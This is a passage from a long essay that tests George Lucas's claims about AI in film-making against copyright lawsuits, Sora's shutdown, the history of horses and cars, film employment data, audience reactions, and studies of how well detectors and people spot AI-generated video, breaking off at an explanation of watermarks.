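Gizmodo drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argued that Lucas's digital revolution put computers in people's hands, while AI "takes that out of humans' hands". The comparison of the corridor shots partly supports this, since many of the decisions that ILM's staff made would pass to the model.

Choosing is creative work, and Lucas did a great deal of it on the prequels, but choosing among finished clips differs from specifying one, because a person can reject many clips without having made the one they keep. The usual objection is that people still write the script, compose the prompts, reject most of the results and edit the rest. In *Crossed Wires*, Boykey Sidley (2026) credited human talent, "perhaps even exceptional" talent, for the writing and direction of a 110-minute AI film whose cast consisted of lookalikes and invented people.

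Film-makers have always left things to chance and to other people. A director doesn't decide how each fold of a cloak falls, and long before diffusion models, effects artists used simulations to work out how water splashes or cloth hangs. Generative video can be seen as an extension of this delegation, but it differs in how a wrong result is corrected. In a simulation, an artist can change the thickness of the liquid or the force of the wind, because a programmer wrote rules that include those quantities. A director can tell an actor to look more frightened. A diffusion model has no separate setting for the stiffness of a cloak unless its makers add one, so the user has to reword the prompt or supply an example and try again.

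Gizmodo's objection therefore applies strongly to a film made from text prompts but only weakly to the digital de-aging of Harrison Ford. The objection may also weaken as users gain more control over what the models generate. In September 2025, OpenAI advertised its second video model as more controllable than earlier systems.

### Other people's films

PC Gamer's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like rejecting cars* objects to how generative AI was made, not to a lack of control. It argues that a digital camera is just a camera, whereas companies built generative AI by "more-or-less stealing" enormous amounts of human work, and it finds Lucas obtuse for not addressing this. "Stealing" is a legal conclusion that courts have yet to test in the main film case, but the contrast is sound. Sony designed its camera for Lucas without using anyone's films, and Porter and Duff's arithmetic would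 work even if no earlier picture existed, but a diffusion model trained on no clips would only turn noise into more noise.

Defenders of the technology answer that artists also learn by studying other people's work. Lucas used dogfights from old war films as a guide for the space battles in *Star Wars*. But he did not need to copy millions of films to learn how to direct, and he could not rent out what he had learned to everyone at once. Another answer is to get permission, as ILM did with Ford. In his talk, Bredow spoke of having the rights to the training data when he discussed *Indiana Jones*, but he made no similar statement about the tools behind *Field Guide*.

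The dispute has reached court. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells an image and video generator, because its models could produce characters such as Bart Simpson and Lucas's own Darth Vader. Warner Bros. sued a few months later, and the court has joined the cases. Midjourney argues that training on protected images is fair use (Сизов, 2026). Fair use is a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

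In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios suing Midjourney to hand over some information about their own use of AI but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or privileged, as Law360 reported in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only AI pictures and videos meant for consumers. Midjourney asked the court to lift that limit (Moon, 2026, *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). It argued that if the studios train models on unlicensed work for internal storyboards, this would show the practice is customary throughout the industry. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the search for such documents a fishing expedition. He said the studios wanted to end the copying of their films and programmes, not to stop AI or close Midjourney.

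Evidence of that kind might embarrass the studios, but it would help Midjourney only if it concerned unlicensed material. A studio that trains a model on its own films has not copied anyone else's work. Disney owns Lucasfilm and so employs the people who made *Field Guide*, but it can still consistently sue over Darth Vader if it objects to unlicensed training and not to generative AI as such.

On 29 September the court approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a copy of all the images, videos and captions it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must swear that the copy is complete, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Outsiders seldom see what a commercial generator was trained on. The studios' experts can now search the training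 data for particular films instead of inferring their presence from generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader.

In July 2026, Midjourney also asked the court to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe, in this instance the customers who type the prompts. It relied on a March ruling in which the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios replied in August that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. By mid-October, the court had not ruled on Midjourney's request or on whether the training itself was lawful. Dismissing the contributory claim would not settle the question about training.

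Editors, projectionists and model makers lost work to earlier digital tools, but those tools, unlike video generators, were not trained on what these workers had made. If courts rule against Midjourney on copyright, companies may have to license their training material or do without it. Generators would then become more expensive or more limited, but they would not disappear.

### How much easier?

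Lucas's remark that AI makes films "much easier" to make can be checked against figures disclosed by the makers of a few productions. Bredow said at TED that several artists often work for weeks on one effects shot of three to five seconds. Fields, working alone, made two minutes of film in two weeks, the length of 24 to 40 such shots. This took far less labour, though the quality is not comparable and ILM would not have put the result in a film.

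Kévin Mendiboure's short film *Catacombs* shows more clearly how much work is involved. He had the idea for ten years but couldn't make the film. Dean (2026) reports in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that Mendiboure finally made it alone, using 3,229 AI generations in 242 hours. That is about six ordinary working weeks, with a new generation roughly every four and a half minutes. A short film needs far fewer than 3,229 shots. If *Catacombs* had 150, Mendiboure averaged more than 21 attempts per shot. This is the kind of ease Lucas was talking about for a director who can picture a film but can't afford a crew, though Mendiboure still had to sort through the results and discard many of them.

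Feature films have followed. *Hell Grind*, by the Kazakh director Aitore Zholdaskali, was first shown in May 2026 at the film market held alongside the Cannes festival. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks*, saw it at its London premiere in June and concluded that Hollywood could stop panicking "for now". At Fields's pace, making 90 minutes in two weeks would take 45 artists, so the schedule is little guide to the total labour without the size of the team. Higgsfield, the company behind the film, also has an interest in making the process look quick. It has since opened a free online academy where anyone can study the film's prompts, according to Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*. The film is therefore also an advertisement, though access to the prompts lets other people test the method.

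By early December, Zack London's dystopian science-fiction feature *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which AI generated every image, had opened in a Los Angeles cinema. It was probably not the first of its kind, although CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* called it that. In June, an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, *В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026), mentioned a film about Genghis Khan that had already played in Russian cinemas and been marketed as the first AI feature. Claims to be first are as common in this field as they were among makers of early digital features, and they don't show whether audiences want to see the films.

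The large studios are more interested in cheaper effects than in films without actors. *L’IA promet de transformer vos films et séries* (Grumiaux, 2026) reports that studios have begun to count what they save by using AI to make actors look younger and to retouch sets, but finds the benefit to viewers less obvious. Digital projection also saved studios money, with a less obvious benefit to viewers. Lucas overestimated what digital production would save, which is a reason to wait for audited budgets.

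### What happened to Sora

How easily a film-maker can use generative video also depends on somebody else paying for the computers. OpenAI showed its generator, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December, when it could make clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a second version on 30 September 2025, with dialogue and sound effects synchronised to the picture, and an app for making and sharing clips. The app quickly became one of the most popular in the United States.

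Less than six months later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (Axios, 2026) described Sora as unprofitable and said that ChatGPT would not offer video either. OpenAI told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, now for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). The closure also ended Disney's agreement to license material to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch* (PocketGamer.biz). One of the best-known attempts to settle the disputes over training and characters by contract therefore ended for reasons that had little to do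 with copyright.

The Sora app and website closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the last day for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Anyone halfway through a film had to finish quickly or move to another generator, which would not reproduce the same faces from the same prompts. Lucas never faced that risk with his cameras, because the four Sony HDW-F900s on his set would have kept working even if Sony had stopped making them.

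Work on AI video continued after Sora closed. Google and xAI carried on with their own generators, and in October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring the model back. Katzenberg, whose forecast had featured in Bredow's headlines, has joined Sora's former head in a start-up that intends to train its own video models and win over film-makers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. EditDroid's method also outlived the product, but editors could buy an Avid machine and keep it. Most video generators run on the computers of the companies that own them, and are available only as long as those companies choose to run them.

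## The comparison with horses and cars

In Lucas's comparison, the horse and buggy stands for the existing ways of making films, the car for AI, and the driver for the film-maker who adopts it. The sceptic lists the car's faults and prefers the horse. Lucas seems to reason that the complaints about cars were true but cars replaced horses anyway, and that because AI is like the car, complaints about it, however true, won't stop it either. OpenAI's closure of Sora does not refute the comparison, because Lucas was talking about a technology rather than one product, and many early carmakers failed while cars spread.

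Lucas accepts his sceptic's objections about breakdowns, fuel and tanks, so proving that AI does harm is not enough to answer him. A critic has to show either that AI is unlike the car or that people managed to limit the harm from cars. The sceptic in A Rabbit's Foot never mentions crashes, which have killed far more Americans than tanks have.

"There's nothing you can do about it" could mean that AI will continue to exist, that it will displace older methods, or that nobody can shape how people use it. The first claim can be supported without the history of transport. *He's an analog man in a digital AI world* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Netflix told shareholders AI had been used on roughly 300 titles in 2026. The history of the car is more useful for testing the other two claims.

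### How the horse lost its work

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87 per cent, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up from about 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6 per cent a year in the 1940s and 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1958. In 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms. Anyone who judged the tractor by its first decades would have underestimated it, just as digital projection looked like a failure in 2005.

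Farmers switched because a tractor worked faster and cost less to run. A 1943 study of farms in the South found that tractors cut the operating costs of some jobs by up to half. Farmers with small plots of cotton or tobacco kept their mules longest, since they could seldom afford a tractor and its implements. These farmers could still buy feed, but the owners of small cinemas had less choice about switching to digital because distributors stopped supplying film prints.

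This history supports Lucas's point about displacement, although on farms the tractor mattered more than the car. Longreads (2015) names the tractor, the car and the tank as the inventions that made the horse obsolete. The tank was slow to replace the horse. German forces used more than a million horses in the Second World War, and the war involved more horses than tanks, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. The number of horses in America reached its lowest point in the 1970s and has slowly recovered since. Horses are now kept mainly for riding and sport, much as photographic film is still used for a few expensive productions.

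The comparison is flawed because Lucas chose the car when everybody already knew it had replaced the horse. In 2005 he called both digital projection and 3D inevitable, but 3D soon faded. A film-maker cannot tell from the car's success whether AI will be more like digital projection or 3D.

### How people changed the car

In 1923, the first year with an estimate of the miles Americans drove, car crashes killed 18.65 people per 100 million miles. By 2023 the rate was 1.38, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Americans drove 3,247 billion miles that year, so at the 1923 rate about 606,000 people would have died, instead of 44,762.

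The table adds figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics for 1960 to 1975 and from the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* for 2026. The two organizations count deaths slightly differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

| Year | US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | 5.3 |
| 1970 | 4.7 |
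| 1975 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 1.38 |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.12 |

The states began by licensing drivers, but they moved slowly. Massachusetts and Missouri passed licence laws in 1903, but Missouri did not test drivers until 1952, according to the federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). South Dakota was last, introducing licences in 1954 and a test in 1959.

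Meanwhile, courts made it easier to sue car manufacturers. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable to Donald MacPherson, who was hurt when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

By 1965 the death rate was 72 per cent lower than in 1923. Licences and lawsuits don't explain the whole fall, because roads, cars and medical care had also improved. But the rate had stopped falling, and it rose slightly between 1960 and 1965. About 49,000 people died in 1965. That November the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style before safety. The big manufacturers at first resisted a federal law, according to the University of Delaware's history of that Congress.

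Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, together with a law on highways. The federal government could now set standards for every new car. *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a review by the CDC, the US public-health agency, describes how manufacturers then fitted head rests, seat belts, impact-absorbing steering wheels and shatter-resistant windscreens. Highway engineers added barriers, better lighting and signposts that snap when a car hits them. The death rate fell by more than a third between 1965 and 1975, though the national speed limit that Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel probably helped.

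NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The estimate may be generous, because NHTSA writes those standards and carmakers might have fitted some of the equipment anyway. But a law could matter even when the equipment was already in the car. In 1981 about 11 per cent of Americans wore seat belts. States began to require their use in 1984, and by 1997 the figure was 68 per cent, according to the CDC.

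None of this stopped Americans from driving, and they drove ten times as far in the late 1990s as in the mid-1920s. Lucas's sceptic was wrong to think that the buggy could remain in common use, but Lucas is also wrong if he means that nobody could do anything about the car's dangers. Unfortunately, Congress did not act until 63 years after the first state licence laws.

Digital Camera World made a similar case for AI, without the history. Its writer thought it as extreme to say that nothing can be done about AI as to say that AI should not exist, and asked for a world in which AI exists and "we do indeed do something about it". He objected to generative AI that takes existing work regardless of copyright. He also argued against Lucas from Lucas's own remark that films sell emotion, which the writer thinks generative AI strips out. The article doesn't say what anyone should do, and the history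 of the car supports its general approach more than any particular rule. The point about emotion is weaker, because Lucas could reply that viewers will decide whether a film moves them, however it was made.

### Are film workers the drivers or the horses?

When Lucas says "easier for us," he places himself and other directors in the role of the driver. It is less clear whether the crew are like coachmen, who could learn to drive a car, or like horses, which cars made unnecessary. Some of ILM's optical-printer operators and model makers did learn to use computers.

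In 1983, the economist and Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief compared the future of human labour with the decline of the horse. A year earlier, in a passage that Conversable Economist (2016) reprints, he wrote that computers were taking over white-collar work, first the simple tasks and then increasingly complex ones. He saw reasons to believe that human labour would not remain the "principal factor of production".

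His model is worrying because horses had benefited so much from earlier machines. The online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* covers this history. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, yet canals did not reduce the number of horses, because cheaper transport led people to send more goods. Railways cut the number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in 1830 to one in 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine was different because, after decades of improvement, it could do nearly all of the horse's jobs, including the short trips.

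Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage, meaning that there will always be some task at which they fall least far behind the machine. The essay responds with the example of a farmer who has three acres to plough. In a day, a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a horse can plough 1 acre or carry 5 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor ploughs the other two in two-fifths of the day and carries 30 ton-miles in the rest. Without the horse, the tractor needs three-fifths of the day for ploughing and carries only 20. The horse is therefore worth 10 ton-miles a day, even though the tractor is better at both jobs. If 10 ton-miles bring in less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer gets rid of it. Likewise, an effects artist could still be useful alongside a video generator but not useful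 enough to earn a living in Los Angeles.

The best-known reply to Leontief is *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), by the MIT economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee. They accepted that human labour as a whole might decline as horse labour did, but argued that people would not share the horse's fate. People want some things specifically from other people, such as plays, sport and good teaching. People can also own capital and live on the income from machines, vote for laws that protect them, and revolt if nobody listens. The economists also argued that machines would not be able to take over from human workers within the next decade. That decade has passed, so their argument has to rest on the other points.

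In film, those points protect some people much better than others. An audience may want to see a human actor, but an artist who paints out a safety wire succeeds only if nobody notices the work. Studios own the film libraries, and few of the artists who worked on the films own any part of them. The remaining protections are politics and collective bargaining. Hollywood's writers and actors had struck over AI before Lucas spoke to Brut.

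The horse argument has become popular again with generative AI. Albrecht (2026) replies to it in *You are not a horse*. He notes that the heads of AI companies are prominent among those who predict the end of human work, and that they are not a random sample.

### What has happened to film jobs

The most prominent forecast, from January 2024, comes from a study that the Animation Guild helped to commission on how generative AI would affect American film, television and animation by 2026. According to Animation Magazine (2024), the study estimated that about 118,500 jobs, or 21.4 per cent, would change enough for employers to consolidate, replace or eliminate them. A consolidated job is not necessarily lost, so the number of people out of work in 2026 can't show whether the forecast was right.

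Los Angeles County's film and sound-recording industry lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May 2026, according to state figures reported by People Matters. That was more than 90 per cent of the job losses in the county's information industries, but the figures do not show what caused them.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers have compared artists whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do with artists whose tasks do not. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, written by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, summarises one such study. Special-effects artists and animators scored 0.54 on a scale of exposure to AI, composers and music directors about 0.70, and actors about 0.18. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings followed much the same course in the more exposed occupations as in the others. Employment in some of the exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023,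 but the difference was modest. According to a summary from the Association for Cultural Economics International, the results suggest that AI has so far shifted artists' tasks, and the effects on who gains and who loses may come later.

This is good evidence about the first two years of widely used generative AI, but it leaves out most of what worries film workers. The data end in 2024, the year OpenAI first released Sora. The exposure scores also measure the abilities of language models, not of video generators, which probably explains why actors look so safe.

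Interviews from the following year suggest the same. For *The limits of disruption*, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed 12 visual-effects practitioners and analysed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. They concluded that people often overstate how far AI replaces effects workers or produces the final images. According to an earlier version of the paper, AI was useful mainly for early ideas, quick prototypes and help with decisions. The interviews can show how studios use AI, but 12 are too few to measure how many people studios employ.

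The industry also has older problems. After news broke in November 2026 that Disney had cut thousands of jobs, the film historian Kate Fortmueller said that the cuts fitted a general contraction (Cameron, 2026, *What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs*). Studios and streaming services have been making fewer programmes since the boom of 2013 to 2022. Miranda Banks, who studies film and television labour, attributed the layoffs to shareholders' expectations and said that hopes for AI far exceeded its current use in Hollywood. Even on her explanation, AI could contribute to job losses before it can do the work, if managers cut jobs because investors expect it to save money.

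Debt is another cause. Skydance owes nearly $87 billion after its merger with Warner Bros. Discovery and wants to save $6 billion a year. A company with that much debt would look for savings even if video generators didn't exist. *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company's head, David Ellison, promised AI would make production faster and cheaper without replacing artists. A few weeks later, *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (Lang, 2026) relayed a Los Angeles Times report of possible cuts on a much larger scale.

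Some hiring has moved towards AI. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) cites a Los Angeles Times investigation in which almost 30 of 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June 2026 were related to AI. That is about one in eight, but the total is small, and a vacancy for an AI engineer is of little use to a model maker.

Executives have been careful about what they promise. Shawn Walsh of the effects company Cinesite, speaking on a panel with the head of ILM at a conference in Turin in October 2026, said that artists would be needed "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition "to whatever we're transitioning to" (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). He did not say how many artists would be needed, or for how long after the transition.

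The effect on jobs depends largely on whether AI makes workers more productive, as canals did for horses, or replaces them, as tractors did. Netflix said that AI had halved the cost of effects in some scenes, and Albert Cheng, who runs Amazon MGM's AI studio, said it could fit "five movies into what we would typically spend on one", as Osmonbekov reported. If Amazon makes all five, the total amount of work might not fall. This happened with digital effects for decades, as directors asked for more and more shots. But studios are now making fewer productions, so employing fewer people per film will probably mean fewer jobs.

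### Has the public rejected AI?

Christopher Nolan told Agence France-Presse that the public had "thoroughly rejected" AI, a remark that is the focus of Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*. Asked on a French podcast whether AI was a Trojan horse, he said it was one made of glass, in which everybody can see what is going on, according to Dawn. He thought young people were especially suspicious of AI. If he is right about the public, Lucas's comparison fails, because drivers wanted cars.

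A features site at Goldsmiths, University of London, quotes Nolan as saying that people should be sceptical of the motives of those who supply AI, and that "we'll get the best out of a new technology" that way. He did not call for a ban, and his view is closer to Digital Camera World's middle position than to that of the sceptic who would keep the horse and buggy.

As evidence, Nolan cited *Backrooms* and *Obsession*, two horror films with practical effects that drew young audiences, according to tbreak (2026). His own film, *The Odyssey*, then took $264 million in its opening weekend on a production budget of $250 million, though it had not yet recovered its costs because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales. These results show that a film can still attract a huge audience without advertising AI, but not that the same people would avoid a film that used it.

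*The Odyssey* is a particularly poor test because Nolan made it. The box-office analyst Paul Dergarabedian told Osmonbekov that people in Comscore's audience surveys rarely give the director as their reason for buying a ticket, and that Nolan is one of the few exceptions. But he thought handmade work was part of Nolan's appeal. Some fans crossed oceans to reach one of the 41 cinemas that showed the film on 70-millimetre prints, which suggests at least a devoted minority will go to great trouble for such work.

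There is also evidence against Nolan's view. The popularity of the second Sora app suggests that many people were willing to make and watch AI clips, though watching a free clip on a phone is a smaller commitment than buying a cinema ticket. A fair test would need films that audiences know to be AI-made, with wide releases and ordinary marketing. The release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was too small to settle the question.

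Film Stories argued that generative AI's dominance will not be inevitable if audiences avoid films visibly made with it. This depends on viewers noticing the AI. They can refuse a film made entirely with it if they know how it was made, but they are much less likely to notice a retouched set or a face made to look younger in one of Netflix's 300 titles, just as most moviegoers did not notice when multiplexes stopped using film prints.

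## Whether AI can identify fakes and their origin

Lucas claims in A Rabbit's Foot that AI can tell people "when something is fake and where it came from", but these are two separate tasks. A program might recognise that a clip is AI-generated without identifying whose films the model was trained on. A digitally signed file can identify the camera that recorded a scene, even if actors staged it.

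### How a detector learns

A detector is a program that estimates from the content alone whether a model made an image, video or sound. To build one, programmers collect thousands of labeled clips, both genuine and fake, and train a neural network to give each a score from 0 (genuine) to 1 (fake). For a score of p, a standard training penalty is −ln p if the clip is fake and −ln(1 − p) if it is genuine. A fake that scores 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22, while one that scores 0.1 gets 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Someone then chooses a threshold above which the program flags a clip as fake. Lowering it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

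The network learns from real and fake clips without being given a description of a fake, so it can use any difference between the two sets, including an accidental one. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found an example in Skyra, a detector built on a language model that can examine video. One version caught 34 per cent of the fakes from one generator when their length varied. When the researchers fixed the length at about five seconds and kept everything else the same, it caught 96 per cent.

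Skyra, a detector of AI-generated video, receives a time label with each frame. When researchers replaced these labels with plain frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on fake and genuine clips) fell from 68.5 to 54.4 per cent across nine generators. In data released by Skyra's developers, clips that ended at exactly five seconds were unevenly split between fake and genuine, and the detector had apparently learned, in part, to recognise five-second clips.

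Even a detector that relies on real traces of generation can fail when a new generator leaves different ones. Compression also makes detection harder, because many of the traces are faint textures and compression saves space by discarding the finest patterns in the picture, as the tape recorder on *Attack of the Clones* did. Some detectors can miss edited clips because they average the scores of a sample of frames. If 4 of 32 frames come from a generator and score 0.9, and the other 28 score 0.1, the average is only 0.2, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag the clip.

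### Detectors against recent generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on videos of one person speaking to a camera, at an official event or in a studio. They took 271 genuine clips, had a language model describe each one, and used the descriptions to make 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. Every clip was silent and five seconds long. The nine detectors in the main test had all been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces.

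The researchers' main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on a collection made mainly by swapping or animating faces, but between 44 and 70 per cent on DF26. The detector DFD-FCG fell from 94 to 50 per cent.

The detectors had been trained on old data, so the team retrained the best one on clips from one of the new generators. Its AUC then reached at least 93 per cent on three of the four commercial generators, although it had not been trained on fakes from any of them. It stayed at about 70 per cent on the fourth, Kling. Retraining on a different generator's clips lowered the average AUC from 76 to 72 per cent. Detectors might still be able to do what Lucas claims, but their makers have to keep collecting new fakes and cannot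 be sure which ones will help.

Liang and colleagues set a harder test, RA-Bench, with footage of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 genuine clips and a description of what followed, which produced 16,056 fakes. Seven conventional detectors had scored between 68 and 99 per cent AUC on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, their average ranged from 44 to 57 per cent, depending on the generator. When the researchers set the thresholds to flag 5 per cent of genuine clips, the detectors caught on average 6.7 per cent of the fakes from open generators and 4.4 per cent from commercial ones. The best of ten general-purpose AI models, a version of Google's Gemini, reached a balanced accuracy of about 63 per cent.

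The team also compressed, shrank and re-edited 150 genuine clips and their matching fakes to imitate what happens to clips as people share them. Across five set-ups of detectors based on language models, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent, and the detectors labelled almost everything genuine. A detector that works on the original file may therefore fail on the copy that reaches a viewer's phone.

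*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its tests on 11 generators, two general video classifiers averaged AUCs of 52 and 56 per cent. These benchmarks mostly cover published research programs, so a commercial service might do better. A buyer would still need to see its results on generators not used to train it.

### Why most alarms can be false

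Even a much better detector would have trouble if fakes were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine clips. It flags 90 fakes and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 genuine clips. The share of its alarms that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4 per cent.

More than five in six of the clips that the detector flags are genuine. The detector is still informative, because a flagged clip is 15 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random, and only 10 of the 9,415 clips it doesn't flag are fake. It could be used to choose clips for a person to check, but a flag should not be the only reason for deleting a video or accusing the person who posted it.

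The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common fakes are. If half of the 10,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 4,500 fakes and 250 genuine clips, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 per cent were fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for 90 per cent of the alarms to be correct. At the average RA-Bench detection rate for commercial generators, the detector would flag only 4 of those 100 fakes, along with 495 genuine clips if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent.

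### Can people do better?

Lucas said that humans can't recognise fakes because "we're not that smart". The A.V. Club replied that many people are quickly learning to do it. Both are partly right. Whether viewers can recognise a fake depends on what kind it is and what they know about it.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and machines detect fakes. They showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. The students were right 49 per cent of the time, mainly because they took most of the artificial faces for real, while a detector was right 97 per cent of the time. People did better than machines with videos. Another 1,901 students judged 63 per cent of ten-second clips correctly. The better of two detectors, which called most clips fake whether or not they were, was right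 49 per cent of the time.

In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), people identified fakes far better than detection programs did. 271 volunteers rated silent clips of faces on a five-point scale, and their averaged ratings reached an AUC of 93 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the best of ten detectors. But each clip's average combined about 17 people's ratings, which cancels many individual mistakes, so the study compared a group's judgement with that of single programs. Even as a group, the volunteers recognised fewer than half of the fakes made by the most advanced methods. Volunteers who had used AI tools made fewer errors, which supports The A.V. Club's claim.

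People struggled more with the newer videos in DF26. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 53 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the genuine clips. They had recognised at least 70 per cent of the fakes in each of two other collections. They recognised only 25 per cent of the fakes made by one method, which animated the first frame of a genuine clip. They also called 24 per cent of genuine clips fake, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart. Three detectors did much better on the same fakes, with AUCs between 80 and 84 per cent. This is the best support for Lucas here, because the programs used traces that people couldn't see.

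The table gives the percentage of fakes and of genuine items that people or programs identified correctly. BusterX++ is another detector based on a language model.

| Test | Who judged | Fakes | Genuine items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Students | 31 | 67 |
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Better detector | 97 | 97 |
| Videos of people talking (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Students | 50 | 75 |
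| Videos of people talking (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Better detector | 83 | 14 |
| DF26 (Shykula and colleagues) | Volunteers | 53 | 76 |
| RA-Bench (Liang and colleagues) | 20 reviewers | 60 | 72 |
| RA-Bench (Liang and colleagues) | BusterX++ | 6 | 94 |

A person who suspects everything will catch every fake, so the last column matters as much as the one before it. If the DF26 volunteers judged the 10,000 clips in the earlier example at the same rates, they would suspect 53 fakes and 2,376 genuine clips. People probably suspect fewer clips when nobody has asked them to look for fakes.

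Runway, a company that sells a video generator, tested 1,043 people on 20 clips each and reported that they were right 57 per cent of the time. Of these, 99 people got 15 or more right. About 22 would have done so by guessing, so some people probably do have some skill at this. The company benefits from showing that its clips look real, but its result is close to those of the university studies. Some differences in ability are well established. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at spotting artificial ones.

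Training can help people spot AI-made portraits. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, gave 524 people a short video and practice questions on the flaws in such images. People who learned the particular flaws of images made through GPT-5 improved from 82 to 94 per cent accuracy, while those who got general advice stayed at about 75 per cent on the same kind of image. With another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, general advice lowered accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent because people began to suspect genuine photographs. The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant loss of accuracy. Newer images were not always harder to identify, since the two newest generators gave portraits a polished look that many people noticed before any training.

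In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), half an hour with an expert also improved intelligence analysts' judgement. But *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that people were barely better than chance at judging portraits and improved little over repeated sessions. Seeing more fakes may teach people less than having somebody point out the flaws. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the largest gains were also among people who had learned about the one generator used in the test. Someone scrolling through a phone has no such help, and looks at each picture for far less than ten seconds, the time participants in the 2025 study needed to do clearly better than chance.

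### Watermarks

A detector has to guess from whatever traces a generator leaves behind. A watermark is a signal that the generator's maker deliberately hides in the content for software to recognise later. In one simple kind, the maker keeps a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each of a million pixels, and adds it to the image's brightness values. These run from 0 to 255, so the change is too small to see.

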